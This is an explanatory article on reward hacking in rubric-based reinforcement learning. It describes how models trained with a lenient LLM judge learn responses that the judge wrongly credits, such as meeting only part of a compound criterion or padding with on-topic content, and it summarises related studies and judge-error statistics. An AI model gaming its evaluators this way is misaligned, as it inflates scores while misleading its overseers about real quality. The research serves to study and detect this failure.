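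Suppose the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria. If the panel unanimously rejects four, splits on two and accepts four, the rate is 40%. Split votes do not count as errors, so the measure is conservative.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the medical run on larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and kept GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

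The exploitation rate is a share, so it can rise when genuine improvements run out, even if the number of wrong credits does not grow. The rewards are better evidence. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then levelled off and ended near 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising until about the end.

On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge also improved and then declined. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues put this loss at 25% of the gain, although their scores give 19%. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. Training with the weak judge still improved the model overall, but the later part of the training was wasted or slightly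 harmful.

A developer who watched only the training reward would have had no reason to stop training. The researchers suggest a warning sign that doesn't require the panel. They had the model write responses with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those responses with and without the rubric. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward.

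### How a fixed error grows during training

The training judge was unchanged, but it was grading a different mix of responses. Its errors can cause such a shift, as a small example shows. A medical prompt has five equally weighted criteria, one of which requires the response to name a warning sign and say when to see a doctor. The model writes four responses, each meeting two of the other four criteria.

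Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GRPO, which reinforces a response according to its advantage: its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. A negative advantage makes the response less likely. The judge in this example credits the compound criterion when only the warning sign is present:

| Response | Compound criterion | Correct reward | Correct advantage | Judge's reward | Resulting advantage |
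|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both parts | 0.6 | +1.00 | 0.6 | +0.58 |
| B | Warning sign only | 0.4 | −1.00 | 0.6 | +0.58 |
| C | Both parts | 0.6 | +1.00 | 0.6 | +0.58 |
| D | Neither part | 0.4 | −1.00 | 0.4 | −1.73 |

Training would discourage response B if the verdicts were correct, but with this judge it reinforces B as strongly as A and C, and the model gets no extra reward for saying when to see a doctor. Fan and Yoon (2026) likewise point out in *MetaRubric* that removing one wrong credit can reverse the sign of a response's advantage.

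Responses like B then become more common, mainly replacing responses like D. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 60% of half-met criteria throughout training. If 10% of responses half-meet a criterion at the start, 6% of all responses receive wrong credit. Once 50% of responses half-meet it, 30% receive wrong credit. The judge is no worse at recognising partial satisfaction, but there are five times as many half-met cases. Eventually almost every response in a group receives credit. The criterion then no longer separates the responses, so training cannot teach the model to meet the missing half of the criterion.

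Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately produced a similar effect. They trained two small models on arithmetic problems and introduced errors into the program that checked the answers. In one version, the checker gave full credit to wrong answers close to the right one, much as an over-crediting judge does with a partly met constraint. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly all of the models' wrong answers. Training then stalled below the level the models reached with a correct checker, because almost every response already earned the full reward.

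Random errors mostly just slowed training, even when the checker wrongly rejected half of the correct answers, because the models could not learn to trigger errors that occurred by chance. The initial error rate also did not predict the damage. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it rewarded a smaller range of wrong answers, yet the models ended up worse.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why random errors do less harm. A model should keep improving as long as the judge credits correct responses more often than incorrect ones. If this condition is applied to single criteria, GPT-4o-mini easily met it in medicine. It credited about 73% of the met criteria and 14% of the unmet ones, assuming as before that the panel accepted 25% of all criteria. Random errors at those rates should only have slowed learning. The late decline in the panel's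 reward and the HealthBench score suggests that the trained model had instead learned to produce responses that GPT-4o-mini wrongly credits.

Using many criteria does not remove such errors. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) explains that independent mistakes partly average out across a rubric, but systematic or correlated ones do not. A judge that regularly overlooks the last part of a compound criterion will do so on every rubric with such criteria.

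Partly met criteria may be especially easy for a model to exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave judges known biases, such as a preference for certain words or for self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs, after between 68 and 478 steps. It tended to do so sooner when the favoured feature often accompanied good responses. Naming the warning sign without saying when to see a doctor probably often accompanies good responses too, since it is better than doing neither. Applying the result to partly met criteria is at most a reasonable guess, because there were only six cases of hacking and none involved a bias towards partial satisfaction.

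*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, supports the distinction between random and exploitable errors. It concludes that the harm depends less on how often a judge or checker errs than on whether the model being trained can find the errors and trigger them repeatedly. But 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and several central results come from a single training run. Both limits also apply to the study by Mahmoud and colleagues.

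### Which criteria the judges wrongly credited

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs and sorted them by cause:

| Type of error | Share of all wrong credits |
|---|---|
| **Compound criterion met only in part** | **36.0%** |
| A required element is missing | 32.9% |
| A required list is incomplete | 3.1% |
| **Unstated content treated as stated** | **34.6%** |
| The judge infers a claim that the response never makes | 17.9% |
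| The main claim is there, but its required reason or qualifier is not | 16.6% |
| **Imprecise match** | **29.4%** |
| The response only covers the same broad topic | 21.1% |
| The response gives a related but different concept | 8.3% |

The grading prompt told the judge to answer false if the response failed any part of a criterion, so an unclear scoring rule cannot explain the wrong credits for compound criteria. The only exception was for examples after phrases such as "for example", where one example was enough. The errors are what one would expect if GPT-4o-mini stopped checking after finding one required element, although it may also have applied the exception too widely.

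The 36.0% probably understates the role of partial satisfaction, because a response that makes a recommendation but omits the required reason has also met part of its criterion. Adding those cases brings the share to 52.6%. The two types differ little, since a recommendation and its reason are two required elements.

However, the verdicts were binary, so neither the judges nor the panel labelled any criterion partial. The figures also leave out the partly met criteria that the judges correctly refused to credit. They therefore measure how much of a judge's over-crediting involves partial satisfaction, not how often the judge misses it. Compound criteria might account for a third of the errors simply because rubrics contain so many of them.

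Language models also sorted the failures by type. GPT-5.4 read the explanations from the training judge and the panel and described each failure in a sentence, and GPT-5.4-nano assigned that sentence to a type. GPT-5.4 was also a member of the panel. Its instructions presupposed that the training judge was wrong, so it had no way to report that the judge had been right and the panel too strict.

On about 3,200 expert labels per domain, for responses by older GPT-4 models, the panel's unanimous rejections matched the experts with a macro-F1 of about 0.80. GPT-OSS-120B did equally well, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science. The panel was more reliable than GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, but by a smaller margin than the training results might suggest. Any mistakes the panel shares with the training judges are not counted as exploitation.

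Fan and Yoon avoided some of these difficulties with a deletion test. They took 1,000 responses that a judge had credited during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the credited criterion but keep the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited in the intact responses, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the two models still credited 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively.

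The deletion test concerns content that is wholly absent, so the correct verdict is "no" rather than "partial". It still complicates the explanation that judges stop after finding one element, because no required element was left to find. For GPT-4o-mini at least, general leniency or a tendency to credit text on the right topic must also play a part. The result depends on how completely GPT-5.5 removed the content.

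### What a stronger judge changes

GPT-OSS-120B produced about one seventh as many wrong credits as GPT-4o-mini, but the types of error occurred in almost the same proportions. Those proportions also barely changed during training or between medicine and science. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors reflect basic difficulties of checking rubrics rather than weaknesses of one model. That may be right, but OpenAI made both judges and the models that described and sorted the errors, so a judge from another developer would be a better test.

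A strong judge also cannot correct a rubric that rewards the wrong things. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three judges preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without them. The judges rated the trained model's responses as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much more long-winded. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of content, so the model could score higher by adding material even when the judge applied every criterion correctly.
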